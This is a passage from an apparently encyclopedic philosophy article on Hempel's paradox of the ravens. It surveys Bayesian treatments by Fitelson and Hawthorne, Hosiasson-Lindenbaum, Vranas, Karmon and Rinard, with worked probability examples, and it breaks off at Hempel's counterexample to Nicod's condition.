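A more damaging objection appeared some sixty years later, from two philosophers who thought that Hempel's diagnosis was largely correct. Fitelson and Hawthorne, in *How Bayesian Confirmation Theory Handles the Paradox of the Ravens*, distinguish two claims that are easy to confuse:

- The unknown-object claim: if we know nothing about an object and learn that it is neither black nor a raven, this confirms H.
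- The known-non-raven claim: if we already know that an object is not a raven and then learn that it is not black, this confirms H.

The ice example is meant to show that the unknown-object claim is true, that the known-non-raven claim is false, and that people reject the first because they mistake it for the second. But Hempel's satisfaction criterion does not allow the first to be true and the second false.

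Hempel's criterion requires the report, together with any background knowledge, to entail the restricted hypothesis, which for a fire truck is "if the truck is a raven, it is black". The facts that the truck is not black and not a raven entail this sentence, and the entailment does not depend on which fact we already knew. So if the truck confirms the hypothesis when we examine it without knowing what it is, it also does so when we already know it is not a raven.

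The conflict arises because support under the criterion survives any further facts about the same object, a property that logicians call monotonicity.

Restricting background knowledge to general statements does not remove the difficulty. The extended version of Hempel's definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this restriction, which excludes "this truck is not a raven". But "no ice contains sodium salt" is a general statement. Together with the report "this is ice, and it does not burn yellow", it entails "if this is a sodium salt, it burns yellow". The definition therefore counts the ice experiment as support for the hypothesis, although Hempel used it as his example of an irrelevant result.

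Fitelson and Hawthorne know of no earlier discussion of this conflict. They suspect that people missed it because Hempel switched between treating objects and treating reports as what confirms a hypothesis. If we think of the objects, it seems natural that a mysterious lump should confirm the hypothesis and a piece of ice should not, but the reports contain the same two facts in both cases.

They also consider a reading that might rescue the contrast. If we know that an object is a raven, we can deduce from H that it is black, and if we know that it is not black, we can deduce that it is not a raven. But if we know that it is not a raven, we can deduce nothing about its colour, so perhaps its colour cannot confirm H. This reading is in effect the definition of confirmation as correct prediction, which Hempel had rejected as too narrow. Fitelson and Hawthorne hold that monotonicity affects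 the prediction definition too, but they omit Hempel's proviso that the prediction must not be deducible without the hypothesis. With the proviso, a known non-raven cannot confirm H, because we already know the only thing we could have predicted about it from H. The prediction definition therefore fits Hempel's diagnosis better than his own definition does.

### Background knowledge as a third term

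In a probabilistic account, confirmation is a relation between three things: the evidence, the hypothesis and the background knowledge. The two claims therefore become different inequalities:

- Unknown object: P(H given non-black and non-raven) > P(H)
- Known non-raven: P(H given non-black and non-raven) > P(H given non-raven)

The two inequalities have the same left-hand side but different right-hand sides, because someone who already knows that the object is not a raven starts from a different probability. One inequality can therefore be true while the other is false.

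Suppose a toymaker puts one toy bird in each of two boxes. For each box, one coin toss decides whether the bird is a raven or a dove, and another decides whether it is black or white. The hypothesis is that every raven in the two boxes is black. Each box has a 1/4 chance of holding a white raven, so the hypothesis has a probability of 3/4 × 3/4, or 0.5625. If the first box turns out to hold a white dove, only the second could hold a white raven, so the probability rises to 0.75. How much the bird's color or kind changes the probability depends on which we learn first.

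| Order in which we learn about the first bird | At the start | After one fact | After both facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is a dove, then it is white | 0.5625 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| It is white, then it is a dove | 0.5625 | 0.375 | 0.75 |

In the top row, learning the colour of a bird we already know to be a dove changes nothing, as with the ice. In the bottom row, we first learn that the bird is white, so the hypothesis could be refuted, since the bird may be a white raven. Learning that it is a dove removes that risk, as the analysis of the unidentified substance did. Both orders end at the same figure, so the unknown-object claim is true here and the known-non-raven claim is false.

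The example is crude, because the contents of one box have no bearing on the contents of the other. All the support comes from ruling out a possible counterexample, and a black raven in the first box would also raise the probability to 0.75. But we expect a black raven to be evidence about other ravens too.

Maher (1999), in *Inductive Logic and the Ravens Paradox*, worked in a richer setting, the inductive logic of Rudolf Carnap. Carnap hoped to derive probabilities from logical principles, without any factual knowledge, in systems where observed cases do affect what we should expect of unobserved ones. Maher proved that in such a system

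P(H given non-black and non-raven) = P(H given non-raven).

The colour of an object that we know is not a raven does not affect the support for H. This makes Hempel's remark about the ice precise, and starting with no factual knowledge corresponds to his methodological fiction. Like Hempel, Maher explains the paradox by saying that people accept a false principle because they confuse it with a similar true one.

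Most Bayesians today doubt that logic alone can fix probabilities, and they start from what people actually know, so the equation need not hold. Sprenger adapts an example that Good published in the early 1960s, in which a child has seen many crows and ravens, all of them black, and no other black things of that size. One day she sees a white crow. She knows that it is not a raven, but she reasons that if crows can be white, perhaps ravens can be too. Given what she knows, the colour of this non-raven lowers the probability that all ravens are black.

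## How much support does a red fire truck give?

In his 1946 reply to Whiteley, Hempel stressed that his paradoxes concern whether an object confirms a hypothesis, not how strongly. Many philosophers have nevertheless tried to solve them by considering the strength of the support. They hold that a red fire truck does support H, but so slightly that people think it gives no support. Hosiasson-Lindenbaum published an answer of this kind in 1940.

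### Hosiasson-Lindenbaum's answer

Janina Hosiasson-Lindenbaum had worked on induction since her Warsaw doctorate of 1926, and according to Sznajder (2022), in *Janina Hosiasson-Lindenbaum on Analogical Reasoning*, her captors in Vilnius probably shot her on 29 March 1942. Her 1940 paper treats the degree to which a sentence b confirms a sentence a as a number, c(a, b), and lays down four axioms for it:

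- If a follows from b, then c(a, b) = 1.
- If b rules out that a and d are both true, then c(a or d, b) = c(a, b) + c(d, b).
- c(a and d, b) = c(a, b) × c(d, a and b).
- If b and d are equivalent, then c(a, b) = c(a, d).

These are in effect the ordinary rules of probability, and she modelled them on axioms that the mathematician Stefan Mazurkiewicz had published in 1932. They do not fix the starting probabilities, so two people can follow all four and still disagree about how probable a hypothesis is.

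Her hypothesis was that every kitchen salt is soluble in water, so the counterpart of the fire truck is an insoluble substance that is not a salt. Unlike Hempel, she took the order of discovery into account. The hypothesis does not imply that a given sample is a salt, so learning that it is one does not support the hypothesis. Once we know that the sample is a salt, the hypothesis implies that it will dissolve, so only its dissolving can serve as support. In the corresponding test of the contrapositive, we start with a substance we know to be insoluble and find that it is not a salt.

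Both tests are successful predictions, so Broad's theorem applies to both, and the less expected result gives more support. Suppose there are 20 kinds of salt and 500 insoluble substances, and that 2 of the salts are insoluble if the hypothesis is false. A salt chosen at random would then dissolve with a probability of 18/20, so the likelihood ratio if it dissolves is 20/18, or about 1.11. An insoluble substance chosen at random would not be a salt with a probability of 498/500, which gives a ratio of only about 1.004. The same two exceptions could turn up in either test, but there are far fewer salts than insoluble substances to search.

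Hempel restated her result in terms of ravens. If there are far fewer ravens than non-black things, a non-black non-raven raises H's degree of confirmation, but by less than a black raven does. He explained this by saying that a black raven confirms a larger portion of what H asserts, though he called this wording suggestive but somewhat misleading.

Hosiasson-Lindenbaum also compared how uniform the two classes are likely to be. She called a class homogeneous with respect to a property if all its members have the property or none do. She imagined many urns, each holding one ball whose colour depended on a coin toss. If we keep drawing from one urn, putting the ball back each time, we can predict every later draw from the first, but if we use a different urn each time, the first draw gives us no information about the others. Similarly, a single test is more informative about a class whose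 members are probably alike.

Her axioms imply that the salts are at least as likely to be homogeneous as the insoluble substances are. The salts are homogeneous if all or none of them dissolve, and the insoluble substances are homogeneous if all or none of them are salts. "All salts dissolve" and "no insoluble substance is a salt" are equivalent, so they have the same probability. But the insoluble substances cannot all be salts, because they outnumber the salts, whereas it is at least conceivable that no salt dissolves. She admitted that this made little difference for kitchen salt, since nobody in 1940 seriously thought that no salt dissolves. The hypothesis that all salts dissolve was already so probable that even another dissolving salt could hardly raise its probability. She suggested the solubility of boron chloride in diethylene glycol as an example that chemists had probably not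 examined.

The result depends on the sizes of the classes and can be reversed. Suppes (1966), in *A Bayesian Approach to the Paradoxes of Confirmation*, considered the hypothesis that all voters in an election district are literate. In his example 75% of the adults are literate voters, 5% are illiterate voters, 15% are literate non-voters and 5% are illiterate non-voters. One voter in 16 is illiterate, but half of the illiterate adults are voters, so an illiterate adult is much more likely than a voter to refute the hypothesis. Suppes therefore recommended examining the illiterate adults. If we use his percentages for the case in which the hypothesis is false, finding that a known voter is literate has a likelihood ratio of about 1.07. Finding that a known illiterate adult does not vote, the counterpart of finding that a non-black object is a fire truck, has a ratio of 2 and is better evidence.

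Hosiasson-Lindenbaum thought such cases were uncommon. Most names apply to fewer things than their negations do, so most generalisations that come to mind are like the one about ravens, with a subject that covers fewer things than the negation of the predicate.

### Hempel's objection about counting

Hempel doubted that the numerical assumption can always be made, because it depends on what the language of science counts as an individual. Physicists who describe fields often refer to regions of space and time rather than objects. In such a language H becomes "every space-time region that contains a raven contains something black". Even a single raven lies within infinitely many overlapping regions, and so does a single non-black thing. Hempel pointed out that the two classes of regions are infinite and equally large, each with as many members as a line has points, so the regions with ravens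 are not the smaller class.

He conceded that the language of regions looks artificial for ravens, and that her assumption may well hold in a "thing language", whose individuals are physical objects of finite size. But he said that even there, for each hypothesis, we need evidence that the first class is much smaller than the second, which is often hard to get.

Bayesians usually avoid the problem with infinite classes by comparing how likely we are to draw a member of each class. A dart is less likely to hit the bullseye than the rest of the board, even though both contain infinitely many points. This does not remove the arbitrariness Hempel noticed, because we still have to say how we draw a region and which regions are likelier to come up. Vranas assumes a finite population for this reason.

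### The standard Bayesian solution

The modern version considers one object, drawn at random from everything there is, and assumes that we learn its colour and its kind together. It makes three assumptions, all relative to what we already know:

1. The object is far likelier to be non-black than to be a raven.
2. The probability of drawing a raven is the same whether H is true or false.
3. The probability of drawing a non-black thing is the same whether H is true or false.

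For example, suppose that a world of 10,000 objects contains 10 ravens and 9,000 non-black things whether or not H is true, and that half the ravens are black if H is false. If H is true, all 10 ravens are black, so all 9,000 non-black things are non-ravens. If H is false, 5 ravens are non-black, so only 8,995 of the non-black things are non-ravens.

The likelihood ratio for each kind of object is the number of such objects if H is true divided by the number if H is false. The last column gives the probability of H after someone draws an object of that kind, if the prior probability is 0.5.

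| Object drawn | Number if H is true | Number if H is false | Likelihood ratio | Probability of H afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black raven | 10 | 5 | 2 | 0.667 |
| Non-black raven | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Non-black non-raven | 9,000 | 8,995 | 1.00056 | 0.50014 |
| Black non-raven | 990 | 995 | 0.995 | 0.4987 |

The same reasoning gives general formulas. Let r be the probability of drawing a raven, n the probability of drawing a non-black thing, and p the probability that a raven is black if H is false. The likelihood ratios are then:

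- black raven: r / pr = 1/p
- non-black non-raven: n / (n − (1 − p)r)
- black non-raven: (1 − n − r) / (1 − n − pr)

The ratio for a black raven depends only on p. The ratio for a non-black non-raven is always above 1, because the denominator is smaller than n by the probability of drawing a non-black raven. If ravens are rare, that probability is tiny and the ratio is close to 1. The fire truck therefore supports H, but it raises H's probability by only about 0.00014, while a black raven raises it by 0.167.

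Like the black shoe earlier, a lump of coal counts slightly against H. In *Probability and Evidence* (1982), the philosopher Paul Horwich calls this consequence a minor embarrassment. Vranas does not find it embarrassing, because if Bayesians can reply that a fire truck's support for H is too small to notice, they can say the same about the evidence against H from coal.

The amount of support also depends on the population. If we draw only from birds, and 0.01 of them are ravens while the other figures stay the same, a non-black non-raven has a ratio of about 1.0056, ten times as far above 1 as before, while a black raven still has a ratio of 2. Suppes noted that limiting the example to birds does not change which of the two tests is better. But we need at least rough proportions to calculate the amounts, and *Regarding the Raven Paradox* repeats the philosopher Richard Swinburne's doubt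 that people generally know such proportions beforehand.

### Measures of support

The likelihood ratio is only one of several measures of support, and whether a black raven supports H *more* than a fire truck does could depend on which measure we use. Fitelson and Hawthorne list four that Bayesians commonly use. The table applies them to the worked example, leaving out the logarithms often taken of the two ratios, since these only change the scale.

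| Measure of support for H | Black raven | Non-black non-raven |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of H after the observation, minus its prior probability | 0.167 | 0.00014 |
| Probability of H after the observation, divided by its prior probability | 1.333 | 1.00028 |
| Likelihood ratio | 2 | 1.00056 |
| Probability of H given the observation, minus its probability given that the observation is false | 0.167 | 0.0014 |

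The black raven gives more support than the fire truck by all four measures, but it gives about 1,200 times as much by the measure in the first row and about 120 times as much by the one in the last. Saying that a fire truck gives "a thousandth" of the support of a raven therefore means little unless we name the measure.

For the first three measures, the observation that leaves H more probable always gives more support, so comparing the final probabilities is enough. The last measure also depends on how probable the observation was, so it can rank the observations differently. Fitelson and Hawthorne report that under the three standard assumptions, a black raven still gives more support on this measure, as it does on the others.

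A less common measure, considered in *Regarding the Raven Paradox*, removes the difference altogether. It equates support with how much H raises the probability of the observation. In the example, H raises the probability of drawing a black raven from 0.00075 to 0.001, and that of drawing a non-black non-raven from 0.89975 to 0.9. Both rise by 0.00025. The rises are always equal under assumptions 2 and 3, because if H is true, black ravens and non-black non-ravens each gain the probability that non-black ravens lose. However, this measure seems a poor guide to evidence, since it treats a rise from 0.00075 to 0.001 the same as a rise from 0.89975 to 0.9. Fitelson and Hawthorne prefer the likelihood ratio.

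### Vranas's criticism

In the worked example, if H is false, five ravens are non-black instead of black. To keep the number of non-black things at 9,000, assumption 3 requires five more non-ravens to be black. The colours of five ravens have no obvious bearing on the number of black non-ravens, such as lumps of coal.

Suppose instead that the non-ravens are the same in both cases, with 9,000 non-black and 990 black. If H is false, there are 9,005 non-black things, and the probability of drawing one is 0.9005 instead of 0.9. This small change removes the fire truck's support for H, because there are 9,000 non-black non-ravens whether H is true or false, which makes the likelihood ratio exactly 1. The ratio for a black raven is still 2.

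A larger change in the other direction makes the support too strong. Suppose there are 9,000 non-black things if H is true but only 8,500, including 5 ravens, if H is false. The likelihood ratio for a fire truck is then 9,000/8,495, or about 1.06, and the probability of H rises from 0.5 to 0.514. This rise is about a hundred times that in the standard example.

Vranas proved the general point. Let E be the report that the object is non-black and not a raven. Then

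P(H given E) = P(H) × [P(non-black given H) / P(non-black)] ÷ P(non-raven given non-black).

Since hardly any non-black things are ravens, the last term is very close to 1. The term in square brackets therefore determines almost entirely whether E raises the probability of H slightly, raises it a lot or lowers it. If E is to support H by a minute amount, as the standard solution claims, that term must be very close to 1, so assumption 3 must hold at least approximately. Vranas's proof assumes that the initial probability of H is not minute.

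Vranas found that almost nobody had explicitly defended the assumption, despite its importance. The only argument he found came from the philosopher James Woodward, who wrote in 1985 that learning that all masses obey the inverse square law should not change our estimate of how many masses there are. Vranas replied that this persuades only those who already accept the assumption. Someone whose probabilities for the number of non-black things depend on H will expect to revise their estimate of that number if they learn that H is true.

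Vranas also considered a defence of his own. Whether all ravens are black seems to give us no reason to expect a randomly drawn object to be black rather than not, so perhaps the probability of drawing a black one should be the same either way. He showed that this principle leads to contradictions when we apply it to different ways of dividing up the same possibilities. A more familiar principle of the same kind fails in a similar way. If a factory makes cubes with edges of up to 2 centimetres, their volumes range up to 8 cubic centimetres. The chance that a cube has an edge of at most 1 centimetre is one in two if we treat all edge lengths as equally likely, but one in eight if we treat all volumes as equally likely.

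Vranas was also unconvinced by arguments that the assumption is false. Swinburne argued that learning H should lead us to expect more black things than before. Maher argued that a non-black thing is either a raven or a non-raven, and that H rules out the first possibility, so H should make non-black things less probable. Vranas objected that this follows only if H leaves the probability of a non-black non-raven unchanged, as in the example with 9,000 non-black non-ravens in both cases. But that amounts to assuming that a non-black non-raven is irrelevant to H, which Bayesians deny.

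Vranas concluded that a reasonable person may accept assumption 3 but need not. The standard solution is meant to show that a fire truck *should* make us slightly more confident in H, which would follow only if reasonable people had to accept the assumption. He suggested that Bayesians might still explain why the truck seems irrelevant, since people may find the assumption natural and then overlook the tiny support it implies.

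### Comparing the two without independence

Even in the example where the fire truck gives no support, the black raven gives more. This suggests separating the claim that the raven gives more support than the truck from the claim that the truck gives a little. Fitelson and Hawthorne prove the first claim without assuming that the truck supports H.

Their result is easiest to see if we imagine learning the two facts about an object one after the other, and multiply the effects. For a black raven, we learn that the object is a raven and then that it is black:

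ratio for a black raven = (ratio for "raven") × 1/p.

The ratio for "raven" is the probability of drawing a raven if H is true divided by the probability of drawing one if H is false. The factor 1/p measures the support we gain when a known raven turns out to be black.

For a non-black non-raven, we learn that the object is non-black and then that it is not a raven:

ratio for a non-black non-raven = (ratio for "non-black") × 1/(1 − s).

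Here s is the probability that a non-black thing is a raven if H is false. If non-black things outnumber ravens, s is smaller than 1 − p, the probability that a raven is non-black, because non-black ravens are a smaller share of non-black things than of ravens. The factor 1/(1 − s) is therefore smaller than 1/p, which is Hosiasson-Lindenbaum's comparison. In the worked example, 1/(1 − s) is 1.00056 and 1/p is 2.

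So if learning "raven" supports H at least as well as learning "non-black" does, the black raven gives more support in total, because its factor for the second fact is larger. Assumptions 2 and 3 make the ratios for "raven" and "non-black" both exactly 1, but the conclusion holds as long as the ratio for "raven" is no smaller than the ratio for "non-black".

Fitelson and Hawthorne's theorem is a little more general than this. The mild conditions are that, before we look, the object might be a black raven, a non-black raven or a non-black non-raven, and that neither a black raven nor a non-black non-raven would settle whether H is true. Suppose also that, if H is true, a non-black thing is t times as likely to come up as a raven, with t above 1. Then a black raven gives more support than a non-black non-raven provided that

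(ratio for "raven") / (ratio for "non-black") > p + (1 − p)/t.

The right-hand side is always below 1, so the condition holds if "raven" supports H as well as "non-black" does, and it can hold even if "raven" does somewhat worse. With p at 0.5 and t at 900, the right-hand side is about 0.5006, so a black raven supports H more than a red fire truck does even if the ratio for "raven" is only 51% of the ratio for "non-black". If p is 0.95, the right-hand side is about 0.95, so the ratio for "raven" can be at most about 5% lower than the ratio for "non-black".

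They also cover the case in which non-black things outnumber ravens if H is false but not if H is true. No further condition is needed here, because ravens are more common relative to non-black things if H is true than if it is false, so "raven" supports H better than "non-black".

The comparison can hold even when both observations count against H. Suppose that ravens and non-black things are both a quarter as common if H is true as if H is false, with frequencies of 0.001 rather than 0.004 for ravens and 0.2 rather than 0.8 for non-black things, and that p is still 0.5. A black raven then has a likelihood ratio of 0.5, and a non-black non-raven has one of about 0.25. Both lower the probability of H, but the black raven lowers it less. The theorem still applies here, even though assumptions 2 and 3 are both badly wrong.

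It would not apply to someone who thought that ravens would be ten times rarer if they were all black, while the number of non-black things hardly depended on H. For that person, learning that an object is a raven would be strong evidence against H, and learning that it is also black might not outweigh that evidence. Fitelson and Hawthorne regard such opinions as unusual, given what people know about the world. They argue that we would not normally expect learning only that an object is non-black to be noticeably better evidence for H than learning only that it is a raven.

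The size of the advantage follows from a formula they derive from the same mild conditions. Let f be how many times as likely a non-black thing is to come up as a raven if H is *false*. The ratio for a black raven divided by the ratio for a non-black non-raven is exactly

(f − (1 − p)) / (p × t).

If f and t are both very large and nearly equal, this is almost exactly 1/p. If t is a billion and f is within a million of it, the difference is only about 0.1%. Fitelson and Hawthorne think p is plausibly about 0.9 or 0.95, since any non-black ravens would probably be a small minority. The advantage of a single black raven may therefore be small, a factor of about 1.11 or 1.05. This advantage grows with repetition, and if p is 0.95, a hundred black ravens give a likelihood ratio 169 times that of a hundred non-black non-ravens.

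The theorem answers Vranas only in part. It shows, without assumption 3, that the raven gives more support than the truck, but it leaves open whether the truck supports H, counts against it or is neutral. Fitelson and Hawthorne add that if we judge directly that a non-black non-raven makes almost no difference to H, then assumption 3 must hold approximately, by the same mathematics that Vranas used. Someone who is sure the truck is nearly worthless as evidence can therefore infer that the number of non-black things hardly depends on H. This argument gives no reason to accept assumption 3 to anyone who doubts that the truck is nearly worthless, and it cannot explain why the support is small, because it assumes that it is.

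## Do the non-ravens we see add up to strong evidence?

On the standard Bayesian solution, a red fire truck supports H too little for anyone to notice. But people see far more things like fire trucks than they see ravens. The worked example had 10,000 objects, with 10 ravens and 9,000 non-black things. If H is true, someone drawing from these objects at random will see about 900 non-black non-ravens for every black raven, so we need to know how much support those 900 give together.

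Karmon (2026), in *Have Bayesians Solved the Paradox of the Ravens?*, argues that they give far too much for the standard solution to work. Its defenders want the first two of the following claims to be true, and Karmon adds the third:

- Both a black raven and a non-black non-raven confirm H.
- One non-black non-raven gives negligible support compared with one black raven.
- All the non-black non-ravens we see give negligible support compared with all the black ravens we see.

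Karmon counts the third requirement as part of the original paradox. Indoor ornithology was troubling because it suggested we could learn the colour of ravens without seeing any, and we could do that if many objects together gave strong support, however little each gave alone. Anyone who calls this a new puzzle would still have to solve it. Karmon thinks the requirement had gone unnoticed, but Siebel (2004), in *Der Rabe und der Bayesianist*, had already objected that on the Bayesian account a great many non-black non-ravens would substantially confirm H.

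### Adding up the support

If the draws are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, so the logarithms add. Karmon therefore measures support by the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is 0 for a neutral observation, positive for one that confirms H and negative for one that disconfirms it.

In the worked example, the black raven's likelihood ratio of 2 has a logarithm of about 0.69, and the non-black non-raven's ratio has a logarithm of about 0.00056. The logarithms for nine hundred non-black non-ravens add up to about 0.50. Together, these observations raise the probability of H from 0.5 to about 0.62, while the single black raven raises it to about 0.67.

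Karmon's general result uses x, the ratio of black to non-black ravens that we would expect if H were false. In the example x is 1, because half the ravens are black if H is false. For each black raven we see, the support is as follows:

- from the black raven: ln(1 + 1/x)
- from all the non-black non-ravens together: about 1/(1 + x)

The number of non-black things does not appear in either formula. If there were twice as many of them, each would give half as much support, but we would see twice as many for every raven. So the rarity of ravens, which makes the support from one fire truck so small, does not reduce the total support.

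Let p be the probability that a raven is black if H is false. The black raven then provides a weight of evidence of ln(1/p) for H, and the non-black non-ravens together provide about 1 − p.

| Ravens that are black if H is false | x | One black raven | Non-black non-ravens seen per black raven | Their total as a share of the raven's support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0.90 | 39% |
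| 50% | 1 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 72% |
| 90% | 9 | 0.105 | 0.100 | 95% |
| 95% | 19 | 0.051 | 0.050 | 97% |

Fitelson and Hawthorne thought 0.9 or 0.95 was a plausible value for p. At those values, the non-black non-ravens support the hypothesis nearly as much as the ravens do.

These figures slightly favour the standard solution, because they use the number of non-black non-ravens per black raven that we would expect if H were true. Black ravens are rarer if H is false, so when we average over both possibilities, the total becomes 1/(P(H) + x). If x is 1 and the prior probability of H is 1/3, the total is 0.75, which is more than the black raven's 0.69.

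The total support from non-black non-ravens is negligible only if x is extremely small. Karmon shows that if the ravens' support must be at least K times that total, x must be below 2/e^K. If we let the non-black non-ravens provide 5% of the combined support, K is 19 and x must be below about one in a hundred million. If we let them provide only 1%, K is 99, and Karmon compares the limit on x to the chance of winning the lottery six times in a row.

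If x is this small, even one black raven would be a larger proportion of the world's ravens. Someone with such a small x must therefore be nearly certain that if any raven is not black, no raven is black. Karmon sees no reason to believe this about ravens, let alone to believe the equivalent for every hypothesis of this form, for example that no parrot is green unless all parrots are. Even this strange opinion would help only until someone saw a black raven. Seeing one would rule out the possibility that no ravens are black, and x would have to be recalculated from the remaining possibilities, in which some ravens are black and some are not.

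Karmon's sum relies on two simplifications. First, it treats each object as if we put it back before drawing the next. An appendix shows that this hardly matters if we see only a small part of the raven population. For example, if someone sees 100 black ravens, and there would be a million black ravens even if H were false, the correction is less than one part in 20,000. Second, the sum uses only one measure of support. Karmon expects the other common measures to lead to the same conclusion but has not proved it, because the mathematics is harder.

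### Dropping the standard assumptions

Defenders of the standard solution might hope to escape by giving up the assumptions that the numbers of ravens and of non-black things do not depend on H. Karmon argues that this does not help, because the three requirements can hold together only in one of three ways:

- Black ravens are overwhelmingly more common if H is true than if it is false, which again comes to thinking that the ravens are either all black or almost certainly all non-black.
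- If H is true, black ravens are at least as common as non-black non-ravens, which nobody believes.
- The number of non-black non-ravens per black raven falls within a very narrow range if H is false.

Karmon illustrates the third way with a case in which black ravens are ten times as common if H is true as they are if H is false, and there are 1,000 non-black non-ravens per black raven if H is true. If "negligible" means less than a hundredth, the number of non-black non-ravens per black raven if H is false must lie between 9,999.77 and 10,000. If there were a billion per black raven when H is true, instead of a thousand, the range would still be only 0.23 wide. Karmon calls this too exact to take seriously.

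In the worked example, the same condition limits how much the number of non-black non-ravens can depend on H. There are 9,000 of them if H is true. If H is false, we must expect more than about 8,999.93, whereas the standard assumptions give 8,995. (The figure can be a fraction because it is an average over many possibilities.)

The range is narrow, but its upper end is a natural value. Someone who thinks the colour of ravens has nothing to do with the number of fire trucks will expect 9,000 whether or not all ravens are black, and then a fire truck gives no support at all. To satisfy all three requirements, a person would have to come very close to this opinion without holding it.

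Karmon concludes that we should give up the first requirement. A non-black non-raven cannot support H, and there is no reason to think it counts against H, so it must be irrelevant. But Karmon sees no statistical reason why people's probabilities should make it exactly irrelevant, for ravens or for any other hypothesis of this form. On this view, probabilities alone cannot solve the paradox, and something else must explain the irrelevance, such as the difference between natural kinds and other classes.

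### The grandmother who never saw a raven

Karmon asks us to imagine a grandmother who began with much the same opinions as her grandchild and saw much the same sorts of things, except that she never saw a raven or heard what colour ravens are. Suppose the non-black non-ravens the grandchild has seen give as much support in total as the black ravens. If the grandmother is more than twice as old, she has probably seen more than twice as many non-black non-ravens. She would then have better evidence than her grandchild that all ravens are black.

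With the figures from the worked example, the grandchild gains 0.69 + 0.50, or 1.19, for each raven seen, and the grandmother has stronger evidence once she has seen about 2.4 times as many objects as the grandchild. A woman of seventy who had never seen a raven would then know more about the colour of ravens than a birdwatcher of twenty-five. If the standard solution implied this, that would be a very good reason to reject it.

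But most people's surroundings also contain black things, and under the standard assumptions these lower the probability of H. If H is true, the example has 990 black non-ravens, or 99 for every black raven. Each has a likelihood ratio of 990/995, with a logarithm of about −0.0050, so together they come to about −0.499. Karmon does not add this to the other total, but the sum is easy to do:

| Seen per black raven | Number | Total support for H |
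|---|---|---|
| Non-black non-ravens | 900 | 0.500 |
| Black non-ravens | 99 | −0.499 |
| All non-ravens | 999 | 0.0014 |

The two totals nearly cancel because there are 9,990 non-ravens whether or not H is true. If H is true, five more of them are non-black and five fewer are black. Dividing these differences by the ten ravens gives support of about 0.5 from the non-black non-ravens and about −0.5 from the black ones.

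So the grandmother gains only 0.0014 while her grandchild sees one raven and gains 0.69. To overtake the grandchild, she would have to see about 500 times as many objects, not 2.4 times as many.

She could still learn something from non-ravens, because 90.09% of them are non-black if H is true and 90.04% if H is false, and an enormous sample could distinguish the two. The difference bears on ravens only because assumption 3 fixes the number of non-black things in advance, so any non-black things missing among the non-ravens must be ravens. Quiggin (2025), in *Ravens, Shoes and the Structure of Confirmation*, gives a similar, simple case. If we deal two cards from an ordinary pack and the first is red, the chance that the second is black rises from 1/2 to 26/51, because the pack holds a fixed number of red cards. If the colours of a raven and a shoe are instead independent, seeing the shoe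 gives us no evidence about the raven's colour.

Karmon comes close to this sum in a footnote, granting that black non-ravens count against H under the standard assumptions and that their total effect is not negligible. Karmon suggests that people ignore this because a single black non-raven has so little effect. In another footnote, Karmon grants something similar about objects when all we know is that they are not black ravens. Neither footnote compares the negative total with the positive one, and the general argument in the appendix leaves out black non-ravens.

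The cancellation does not satisfy Karmon's third requirement as stated, because that requirement concerns only non-black non-ravens, and their total is still 0.50 against the raven's 0.69. But the cancellation does weaken the reason for the requirement, which was that nobody should be able to learn the colour of ravens by looking at everything else. People who look at everything else also see black things, unless their way of collecting objects excludes black ones.

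The cancellation also depends on black non-ravens greatly outnumbering ravens. Suppose that only 20 of the 10,000 objects are black. If H is true, 10 of these are ravens and 10 are not, and if H is false, 5 are ravens and 15 are not. The black non-ravens then contribute about −0.41 per black raven and the non-black ones still contribute 0.50, leaving about 0.095, or 14% of what the raven contributes. In the real world, black things outnumber ravens so heavily that the remainder should be tiny.

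### Rinard's objection

The negative total protects the standard solution from the grandmother objection, but several philosophers have seen it as a reason to reject the solution. According to Vranas, Swinburne called the consequence "awkward", and others have called it "unacceptable" and "a debilitating weakness". Rinard's *A New Bayesian Solution to the Paradox of the Ravens* (2014) explains the consequence by showing how the probability of drawing a non-black raven changes when we suppose that H is true.

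In the worked example, with a prior probability of 0.5 for H, the chance of drawing a non-black raven is 0.00025. If H is true, that chance is zero, and the other probabilities must change to keep the total at 1. Under assumption 2, ravens must remain as probable as before, so black ravens gain 0.00025. Under assumption 3, non-black things must remain as probable as before, so non-black non-ravens also gain 0.00025. Together these gains are twice what non-black ravens lose, so black non-ravens must lose 0.00025.

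| Object drawn | Probability before supposing H | Probability supposing H | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-black raven | 0.00025 | 0 | −0.00025 |
| Black raven | 0.00075 | 0.001 | +0.00025 |
| Non-black non-raven | 0.89975 | 0.9 | +0.00025 |
| Black non-raven | 0.09925 | 0.099 | −0.00025 |

An observation counts against H if H makes it less probable, so a lump of coal disconfirms H. Rinard finds this as hard to believe as the claim that a fire truck confirms H, since both objects seem irrelevant to the colour of ravens. She says the standard solution has "simply traded one problem for another". She knows that people make mistakes about probability, as in the gambler's fallacy, but thinks we may trust a judgement like this unless it is an example of a known fallacy or there is a good theoretical argument against it.

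Vranas dismissed earlier versions of the objection because coal is only minute evidence against H, but Rinard points out that the three standard assumptions do not guarantee this. In the world with only 20 black things, a black non-raven has a likelihood ratio of 2/3 and lowers the probability of H from 0.5 to 0.4. But this matters only for hypotheses about properties that are rare outside the class in question, and blackness is not rare among non-ravens.

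I would not count the coal as a separate flaw, because anyone who keeps assumption 2 and accepts that the fire truck supports H must also accept that the coal counts against H. Under assumption 2, the probability of drawing a non-raven is the same whether or not H is true. So if H makes non-black non-ravens more probable, it must make black ones less probable by the same amount.

The truck is odd in the same way as the coal. Under assumption 2, learning that an object is not a raven leaves the probability of H unchanged, so all the truck's support must come from its colour. The standard solution therefore implies that the colour of an object we *already know* is not a raven is evidence about whether all ravens are black. This is the known-non-raven claim, which Hempel's ice example was meant to show is false and which Fitelson calls clearly false. Defenders can again say that the effect is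 tiny, but it exists only because of assumption 3, which Vranas disputed.

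## Can a black raven count against the hypothesis?

Disputes about whether fire trucks and coal support H usually assume that a black raven does. Nicod's condition generalises this assumption, and if the condition fails, the derivation of the paradox loses its first premise. Hempel gave a counterexample in a footnote to his 1945 article, but he thought it affected only hypotheses about pairs of objects. Later writers found counterexamples involving ravens.

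### Hempel's pair

Hempel's counterexample was the hypothesis that, of any two people who do not both like each other, the first likes the second and the second does not like the first. If Ann likes Bob but he does not like her, the pair satisfies both halves of the hypothesis when Ann comes first. The hypothesis must also hold when Bob comes first, and there it fails because he does not like her. Any pair that satisfies both halves refutes the hypothesis in the same way.

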